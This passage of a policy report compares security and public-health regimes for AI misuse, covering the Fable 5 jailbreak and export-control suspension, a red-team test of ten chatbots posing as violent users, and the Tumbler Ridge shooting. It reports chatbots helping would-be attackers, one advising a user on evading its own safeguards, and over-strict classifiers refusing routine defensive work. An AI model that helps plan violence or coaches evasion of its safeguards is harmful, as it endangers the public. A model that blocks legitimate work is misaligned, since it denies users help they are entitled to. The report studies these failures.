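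Christian Enemark, who studies health and international security, draws a narrower boundary in *Disease and Security* (2007), reserving the security label mainly for fast-moving outbreaks that inspire unusual dread. A sudden epidemic may justify emergency powers for a few weeks, whereas a disease that kills steadily for decades needs clinics and the long-term cooperation of patients. Enemark's later *Biosecurity Dilemmas* (2017) warns that attention to dreaded diseases can leave more common ones neglected. Enemark's boundary is close to the one in the AI proposal, but it depends on speed as much as on the death toll.

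The smallpox campaign of 2003 shows that problems can arise even with a disease that passes Enemark's test. The Bush administration feared that Iraq or terrorists might release the virus, and planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers as a first step. Fewer than 40,000 volunteered. Officials could not share the intelligence that might have persuaded the rest, the vaccine had known side effects, and some volunteers developed inflammation of the heart. Health workers had to weigh a small but definite risk against a threat they had to take on trust. A health programme usually has to persuade people, so it may not be able to rely on a secret assessment the way a military operation can.

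### Preparing for the largest attacks

A pandemic weapon is the clearest case for treating a threat as a national-security matter, but once someone releases a pathogen, doctors, laboratories and health departments do most of the useful work. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, bases a security strategy on that fact. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser, so the argument comes from inside the security profession.

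Governments have traditionally deterred attacks by making them hard to carry out or by threatening to punish the attacker. The Belfer report judges both methods increasingly inadequate against biological attacks, because AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving more people the ability to do harm. It proposes that governments also reduce what an attack can achieve. If a country can detect an outbreak early, identify its source and produce treatments quickly, an attacker has less reason to expect success.

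Much of the programme that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose would be familiar to epidemiologists. They want a national monitoring system with legal standards for coverage and speed. It would test wastewater and sequence the genetic material in samples without targeting a particular pathogen, so that it could detect unknown viruses. They also want a dedicated biosecurity team in the federal health department and a trust fund that would pay for monitoring over many years, release emergency money automatically and match state spending. Health, agriculture, intelligence and police agencies would work together to decide whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, the task that brought the FBI and the CDC together in 2001.

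The report also recommends security-style measures, including testing AI models before release, screening DNA orders and controlling sensitive biological data. These would give defenders time to prepare. Proposals to delay wide access to dangerous AI capabilities, known as adaptation buffers, follow the same reasoning, but the delay does little good if nobody builds the defences.

Resilience will deter some attackers more than others. A government that wants a military advantage may give up if it expects the other side to recover in weeks. A cult that wants to kill people may go ahead even if it expects far fewer deaths. Monitoring finds an outbreak only after the first people have caught the disease. But a good response reduces deaths whether or not the attacker considered it, and it works equally well against a laboratory accident or a natural epidemic.

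Some security specialists have also stopped aiming for zero risk. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, concludes that the United States will have to accept some biological insecurity and manage the risks. On that view, public health and national security differ less in how much risk they tolerate than the proposal assumes, at least for biology.

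A monitoring system also gives officials results to learn from, unlike most defences against rare disasters. Wastewater laboratories looking for an engineered virus will find flu, polio and measles in the meantime. Every winter they can measure how early they detected outbreaks and how often they raised false alarms, and their staff will have had years of practice if an attack ever comes.

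## What national-security controls ask of model developers

A security agency that wants to keep an AI capability from an adversary has to work through the few companies that build the strongest models. In the United States, officials have asked these companies to provide early access to new models, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it), vet users, share threat intelligence, keep dangerous findings secret, and withdraw a model when ordered. Nearly all of this is voluntary. When the government did use legal force, in June 2026, Anthropic had to take two models offline for eighteen days, and lawyers disagreed about whether the government had that power.

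### What backs each demand

| Demand | What backs it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for testing | Executive order of 2 June 2026; company commitments | No |
| Protection of weights | Company security policies; a publication duty in California | Mostly not |
| Vetted users | The same order; company programmes for trusted partners | Only when an export licence names the users |
| Shared threat intelligence | The order's clearinghouse for software flaws; company commitments | No |
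| Secrecy about findings | Requests from the National Security Agency | Unclear |
| Withdrawal on order | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, if the act covers remote use of a model |

President Trump signed the executive order ten days before the government acted against Anthropic. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft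 from May would have allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models, and its benchmark covers only cyber abilities. The ability to help someone design a pandemic pathogen, the clearest case for a security regime, would therefore not make a model a covered model.

The Treasury-led clearinghouse lets AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate on finding and fixing software flaws. It does not address suspicious users, so it falls well short of the security-cleared partnerships that Hersman and Nelson propose.

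There is little law on protecting model weights. A Biden-era rule would have added them to the export-control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but sets no security standard. Developers also have a commercial reason to protect their weights, since a rival with a stolen copy would get the product without paying for its development.

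### How two models went offline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, which could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks without human help. The company gave it first to 12 American technology and finance firms, in a programme called Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before hackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the programme then strained relations with the government. Officials approved a later list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked, but the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

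That model appeared on 9 June in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

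On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in any country. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had turned off both models for everyone.

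Senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. His department had first evaluated "diversion risks" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), the chance that the model would end up with the wrong people. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

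By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Fable 5 was already refusing a good deal of harmless work, because Anthropic had set its classifiers to block even requests that were probably harmless. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports complaints from security professionals that the safeguards stopped routine defensive work.

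David Sacks, a White House adviser, publicly gave the government's version. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. On this account, the administration imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign of concern. Both versions could be true, since ninety minutes is enough time to make and refuse a request, but not to train and test a new classifier.

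### Whether the order fitted the risk

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Amazon's finding was poor evidence for this. Anthropic tried the same demonstration on eight other models, and all of them could reproduce it. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a Chinese intelligence service would have little need for an American model for this task.

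Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop also reports that, by all accounts, the capabilities Amazon described were not cutting-edge. This jailbreak seems to have provided almost no marginal uplift.

The government had a better argument available. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release, so a way around them was worrying even if the first people to use it had found little. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney calls the government's case persuasive for a similar reason. If officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical facts later.

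That would justify a short pause, but it doesn't fit well with how the episode ended. If officials thought the safeguards as a whole were too weak, a classifier aimed at one technique should not have satisfied them. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If officials were worried only about Amazon's technique, they had switched off a very widely used product over something a cheaper model could do.

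The new classifier is odd for the same reason. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could reproduce the demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse the request, the user gets much the same help. The classifier would then burden legitimate users and barely reduce misuse, so it would fail Anderljung and Hazell's test however accurate it was.

The episode also led Anthropic to promise the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company promised prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, advance copies of its misuse reports, and computing power for government testing. These commitments could be valuable, but Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed to most of these commitments without losing its models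 for eighteen days.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop all new releases, because no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, as the company had said at launch. Government, British and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. A regime that aims for no failures would have to ban such models outright, which the government did not want either.

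After the episode, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposal scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could learn the technique. If officials had had such a scale in June, they would probably have scored Amazon's finding low on the first two. But the scale counts rival models as existing tools, so the least careful developer could set the standard, as with Google's approach.

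### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce officials used a tool they had built for other products. As Just Security explains, the 2018 act lets them privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and they have done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June directive the first known use of export powers on a particular frontier model. The order took effect within hours because the models had never left their developer's control, whereas the gun files of 2013 had spread before officials acted.

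American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Whether this rule applied to Fable 5 depends on whether a user who reads its answers has received any technology.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model counts as an export. The user never sees the weights or the source code, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often complained about. But the rules do not treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer with enough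 time could reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal position more plausible. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. Blocking all use by foreigners would then require showing that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also noted that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, presumably because members thought existing law did not cover it.

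The letter also applied the actor test very bluntly. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, but restricted every foreigner in the world. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, a British hospital's security team would have lost access to Fable 5 while an American criminal would have kept it.

### How much time controls can buy

Some people want controls on access to be permanent. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a nonproliferation strategy modelled on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. As Toner summarises it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, governments would track advanced chips, companies would lock down the weights of models that people could misuse catastrophically,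 and developers would build in safeguards.

The argument for national-security controls is that AI is improving at coding and science, which will at some point make massive attacks much easier. Some people will attempt them, and one success could kill thousands or millions. Nobody can reliably stop such attacks today, so the only safe course is to prevent the models from spreading.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts all of this except the conclusion. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching a few enormous computing centres, but stopping a novice from attacking the power grid means restricting a fixed capability that more people can afford each year. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.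 Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land comes under suspicion because soil contains traces of it.

Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading model and its arrival in models that anyone can get. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can, for example, repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Temporarily holding back open releases makes the buffer longer, as do tests that detect a capability early. Toner concedes that very fast progress might make the buffer too short.

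Recent measurements suggest this gap is already short. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both figures understate how far open models are behind the strongest closed models, which the leading companies have not released. The strongest open models also need expensive hardware, so a person with one gaming computer may have to wait the couple of years that Toner mentions, while a state or a well-funded gang can rent the hardware at once.

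These figures support Toner's argument against any plan to hold a capability back indefinitely. They also show that an American ban on open-weight models would achieve little by itself. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the frontier, so a ban would remove the American models but leave the stronger Chinese ones available.

The Fable order used up some of the buffer. If open models trail by six or seven months in hacking, eighteen days is nearly a tenth of the time defenders have. The order took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from the firms that were using it to repair important software, but it did not slow the Chinese companies building open models, except perhaps by making distillation harder for a while. A control makes the buffer less useful when it stops defenders from using a model without restricting the alternatives available to attackers.

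Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think cyberattacks are an easier problem than biological threats. A few weeks' lead may be enough to patch software, but vaccines, monitoring systems and stockpiles of equipment take much longer. For biology, a lead of three to seven months is close to useless unless the preparations are already under way. Access controls are therefore more valuable for biology, because each extra month matters, but also much less adequate. Controls on materials and laboratory services at least don't become easier to evade each time someone trains a better model.

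### Whether security powers escape scrutiny

Security officials can act quickly and in private, and critics worry that nobody will be able to check them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some support to that worry. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing any lawful use of Anthropic's models, and the company wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred the armed forces and their contractors from using them. According to Herrera and Nolan, no American business had received that label before.

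Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

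The appeals majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every AI developer can influence its models, so this does not explain why only Anthropic received the label. A defender would answer that Anthropic had announced two uses it would refuse, which the military could reasonably consider when choosing a supplier. But declining to give a company a contract is different from punishing it across the whole defence industry, and the announcement offered as the reason for the punishment is very close to the speech that the California court protected.

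So courts do examine security decisions, but slowly, and the June directive ended before one could do so. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the act's public-notice process. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to rule on whether the government could impose them again.

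Some people suspected that the order was another punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Later events weaken that suspicion. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that officials also held back OpenAI's newest model in June over similar fears, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI's model went to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Both companies seem to have faced the same worried officials, though OpenAI avoided a public order.

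*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's reviews to a "secret regulatory regime". VandeHei approves of the government's approach. But the June executive order offers developers a voluntary process, and if officials can in practice reject a model, the public can't tell how voluntary it is. Congress can ask questions about Fable 5 because everyone noticed when it disappeared, but nobody outside the process will notice a model that was never released.

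In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, criticised a different fault, the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" that leaves companies without clear and consistent rules. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that improvised decisions depend on what information happens to reach officials, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its next model may hesitate to tell them. Amazon's report led to a shutdown within a day or so, which does little to encourage other companies to report flaws they find.

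Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is open, fair and based on technical facts. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would begin with voluntary reviews by CAISI, the civilian testing centre, because intelligence agencies tend towards secrecy and have little experience of domestic regulation. VandeHei doubts that any agency except the NSA has the skill to test the strongest models. That may be true of code-breaking, but CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Congress can fix a shortage of civilian experts with funding.

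### The request to pause code-breaking research

The newest requests concern research that companies do before any release. VandeHei writes that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank payments and private messages. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly for fear that China might steal the work.

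VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three had. They said Anthropic had been on hold since October and Google at a standstill since November.

The companies' own account is more guarded. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates. They did not mention a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

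Secrecy makes much more sense here than the Fable order did, because few people hold the findings, one leak could do great damage, and there is a known defence. Newer "post-quantum" encryption standards use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses, and on 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to switch to them. In practice, the secrecy is an adaptation buffer, a short period of silence while defenders change their systems.

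The timing may be tight. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models trail in code-breaking by the same six or seven months as in hacking, they would match December's best public models around June or July. The unreleased models that found the weaknesses are probably stronger, so open-weight models would need some more time to match them, but many banks, hospitals and governments will also need more time to switch than Anthropic and OpenAI.

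The NSA is now considering more lasting rules, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit what commercial users could do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to make such decisions. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The American government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s and failed.

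Requiring clearances for this research would exclude many of the foreign mathematicians who work at American laboratories, because clearances normally go only to citizens, and it would have no effect on laboratories in China. The NSA's right to a first look creates a conflict of interest, because part of the agency's job is breaking codes and it might prefer to use a weakness before anyone repairs it. To its credit, the agency issued its December warning sooner than the companies expected, but outsiders would have no way of knowing if it decided to delay a warning.

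## What a public-health regime would ask of model developers

A public-health agency would want to know what happens across all of a model's users, whereas security officials ask developers to keep dangerous abilities away from particular people. The agency would mainly ask developers to match their safeguards to how much a model adds to a person's existing ability to do harm, publish their rates of misuse and of false positives, report incidents to an outside body, give data to independent researchers, help users in crisis, and refer a user to the police in a narrow set of cases. Police referral has drawn most of the attention since February 2026, when a teenager whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT killed eight people in a small Canadian town.

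### What developers already do

Large developers forbid violent and fraudulent uses and train their models to refuse them. They publish much less about how well this works for home-made guns, pipe bombs or fraud than for CBRN weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether those safeguards are too weak or too strict. Matching safeguards to uplift, the extra help a model gives someone trying to cause harm, would probably loosen some of them. For example, if a search engine explains how a rifle works just as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot's refusal frustrates hunters without preventing misuse.

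The best example of a published rate is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. Unlike news reports, the estimate has a denominator, but OpenAI made it with its own tools and outsiders could not check it. A health agency would want the same estimate for users who seem to be planning violence or fraud, repeated regularly by the same method. It would also want false-positive rates, which companies often leave out, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5 with a stricter classifier.

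California's SB 53 already makes large developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the definition covers catastrophic risks, stolen model weights and loss of control over a model. A shooting planned with a chatbot's help would not count, so the public learns about such cases from police, journalists and lawsuits.

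The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest social networks and search engines. But AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to share about chatbot conversations, so outside studies tend to rely on prompts that the researchers wrote.

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also start sending the state yearly reports in July 2027. The protocol requirement does not cover users who talk about killing someone else.

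Companies also decide for themselves when to call the police. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, the US Stored Communications Act lets a provider hand over a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury, but no US law requires it to. Canadian privacy law also permits disclosure in an emergency but doesn't require it.

### Attacks in which somebody used a chatbot

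On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* recounts that investigators found he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. OpenAI replied that the model had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal acts. Livelsberger probably had more relevant training than almost any other ChatGPT user, so although the chatbot may have saved him time, it is hard to believe that he needed it.

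In May 2025 Guy Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, wounding four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors accused another man of sending him large quantities of chemicals. If the prosecutors were right, a control on chemical sales might have stopped Bartkus whatever the chatbot told him.

The same month, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three girls at his school. Security Management reports that he had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. A knife attack requires no technical help, so if the chatbot contributed, it did so by helping him write and rehearse.

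Together with Michael Gann's bombs in New York, these cases show that people planning attacks use chatbots and sometimes get answers. They are poor evidence of how much chatbots add to an attacker's abilities, because nobody knows what each attacker would have done with a search engine, and police rarely hear of plans that people dropped after a chatbot refused to help.

A chatbot could also contribute to an attack without making the attacker more capable. Months of sympathetic conversation might strengthen someone's resolve to attack, or might talk them out of it. Developers' measures of marginal uplift leave this out because they cover ability, not intention. That may not matter much for a bomb, but in a stabbing, or a shooting with a gun from the family home, the effect on intention could be nearly the chatbot's whole effect.

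Epidemiologists typically use case-control studies for questions like this. Researchers would compare the conversations of people who carried out attacks with those of similar people who talked about violence but hurt nobody. If the attackers had received more detailed help or more encouragement, that would be some evidence that the answers contributed to the attacks, though not conclusive evidence, since determined attackers probably ask for more help in the first place. Researchers could not do this study without the conversations, which the companies hold.

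### A test of ten chatbots

Testers can at least find out what chatbots will say. In *Killer Apps* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ten popular chatbots that it ran with CNN's investigations unit. Researchers posed as users showing an interest in violence, in scenarios based on real types of attack in the United States and Europe, including school shootings, stabbings, assassinations of politicians and synagogue bombings. The prompts contained clues to the user's purpose, such as racist remarks or slang from misogynist forums.

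Security Management reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases. Claude also discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses, often giving the number of a crisis line. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, actively encouraged violence in seven cases. In one exchange, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that it needed to be careful and then gave detailed advice about rifles, so in at least that case, detecting the clues did not change its answer.

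Several companies told CNN that they had updated their models or safeguards since the test. That may well be true, and it could be checked by putting the same prompts to each new model, much as health officials repeat a survey every year, and publishing the results whether or not they improve.

The test has two weaknesses as a measure of danger. It did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, and some of the help it counted, such as a map of a school campus, is often on the school's own website. The published scores also don't show how the chatbots treated harmless requests. A chatbot that refused every question about rifles would have scored very well but been useless to hunters and novelists. CCDH's chief executive argues that the test's requests should have met "an immediate and total refusal". That standard is reasonable for a user who has just praised a school shooter, but it would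 deny other users legitimate help.

All ten chatbots received similar prompts, but their rates of help ranged from below half to 100 percent, so much of the difference must come from developers' choices. A determined attacker can switch chatbots after a refusal, so the most permissive popular chatbot matters most.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, according to Van Dort. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* reports that some of them believed real violence was possible and urged the company to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI's rules required signs of "credible and imminent planning" before a referral, and the company decided the conversations fell short. It banned the account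 without telling anyone outside the company.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. Six of the eight victims were children, and another 27 people were injured. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

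The police already knew a good deal about her. Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that officers had made several mental-health calls to the home, that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, and that police had seized guns from the household, whose lawful owner later petitioned to get them back. Nobody can say whether a report from OpenAI would have prompted someone to look at the household again or would only have been added to an already long file.

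Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She said OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. O'Leary also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

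According to the letter, OpenAI was working on the new criteria several months earlier, so it had begun to revise its rule before the shooting. It evidently did not apply the revised rule to accounts it had already banned. When health officials widen the definition of a disease, they often reclassify old records, partly to keep their figures comparable and partly to find patients they missed. Diab reports that OpenAI agreed in March to review past cases, which was sensible but late.

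OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The family of a badly wounded child sued, and by early September there were 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. The province then sued too. Its central allegation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, is that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

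OpenAI wants the lawsuits moved out of California. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes its argument that the case concerns British Columbia's own police, schools, mental-health treatment and gun rules. That argument fairly describes the other failures but leaves out what went wrong at OpenAI.

On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the conversations made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice about weapons and explosives. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the law will be less of an obstacle to developers who want to report a user, and developers will be less able to cite it as a reason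 for not reporting.

The logs may be the best evidence on uplift from any case so far. The Canadian Press relays reports in *Mother Jones*, based partly on unnamed sources, that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards, praised an ammunition device she had printed and suggested improvements. If she did not use the device in the attack, the advice on it made no difference to the toll, but a safeguard still failed. The bigger failure came after OpenAI's system found her account eight months before the shooting, and the dispute is about what its staff should have done next.

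### Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), known as Bill C-34, four months after the shooting. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on the operators of large social networks and chatbots. It would cover a chatbot only if the chatbot can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user and either has more users than a number the cabinet sets or is one the cabinet singles out as a significant risk.

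The bill would meet some of a health agency's demands better than others.

| Demand | What Bill C-34 would add, as introduced |
|---|---|
| Safeguards matched to uplift | A duty to take adequate measures against harmful content and behaviour, with no test of uplift |
| Rates of misuse and false positives | A published safety plan with counts of user complaints and the company's own assessment of its measures, but no false-positive rate |
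| Incident reports | Counts of notifications to police, but no separate report when somebody uses a chatbot in an attack |
| Data for researchers | Access for accredited organisations on the Commission's order, but not to conversations |
| Help in a crisis | A duty to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a service with a human being |
| Referral | Guidelines on when an operator should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but no duty to do so |

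The help requirement is the strongest of these provisions. It covers users who talk of suicide and, unlike California's law, those who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone else. The chatbot would have to stop immediately and offer a service that is open at that moment. Many people who say they could kill their brother would get an unwanted phone number, but that is a minor nuisance compared with a visit from the police.

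On referral, the Commission would have to issue guidelines for content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that somebody will cause death or serious injury. This standard is looser than the rule OpenAI applied in 2025 because it does not require an imminent attack or a named target. But the guidelines would only advise operators. The bill does not require operators to search conversations for harmful content. Under it, they would describe their criteria for notifying police "if any", so a company with no criteria could apparently say so in its plan and comply.

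Under one provision, an operator's staff could complain to the Commission about the company's safety measures and ask for their names to be kept confidential. This might have helped the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police. But the Commission's job would be to judge the company's compliance, and it would have no particular duty to assess the user.

The bill also leaves out much of the diffuse harm that a public-health regime would cover. Its list of harmful content includes incitement to violence and training for terrorism, but not fraud. It defines terrorism as requiring a political, religious or ideological purpose, so a chatbot that explained bomb-making to a man with a grudge against his employer might not be communicating harmful content under the bill, provided it did not encourage him. The government could fill some of these gaps by regulation.

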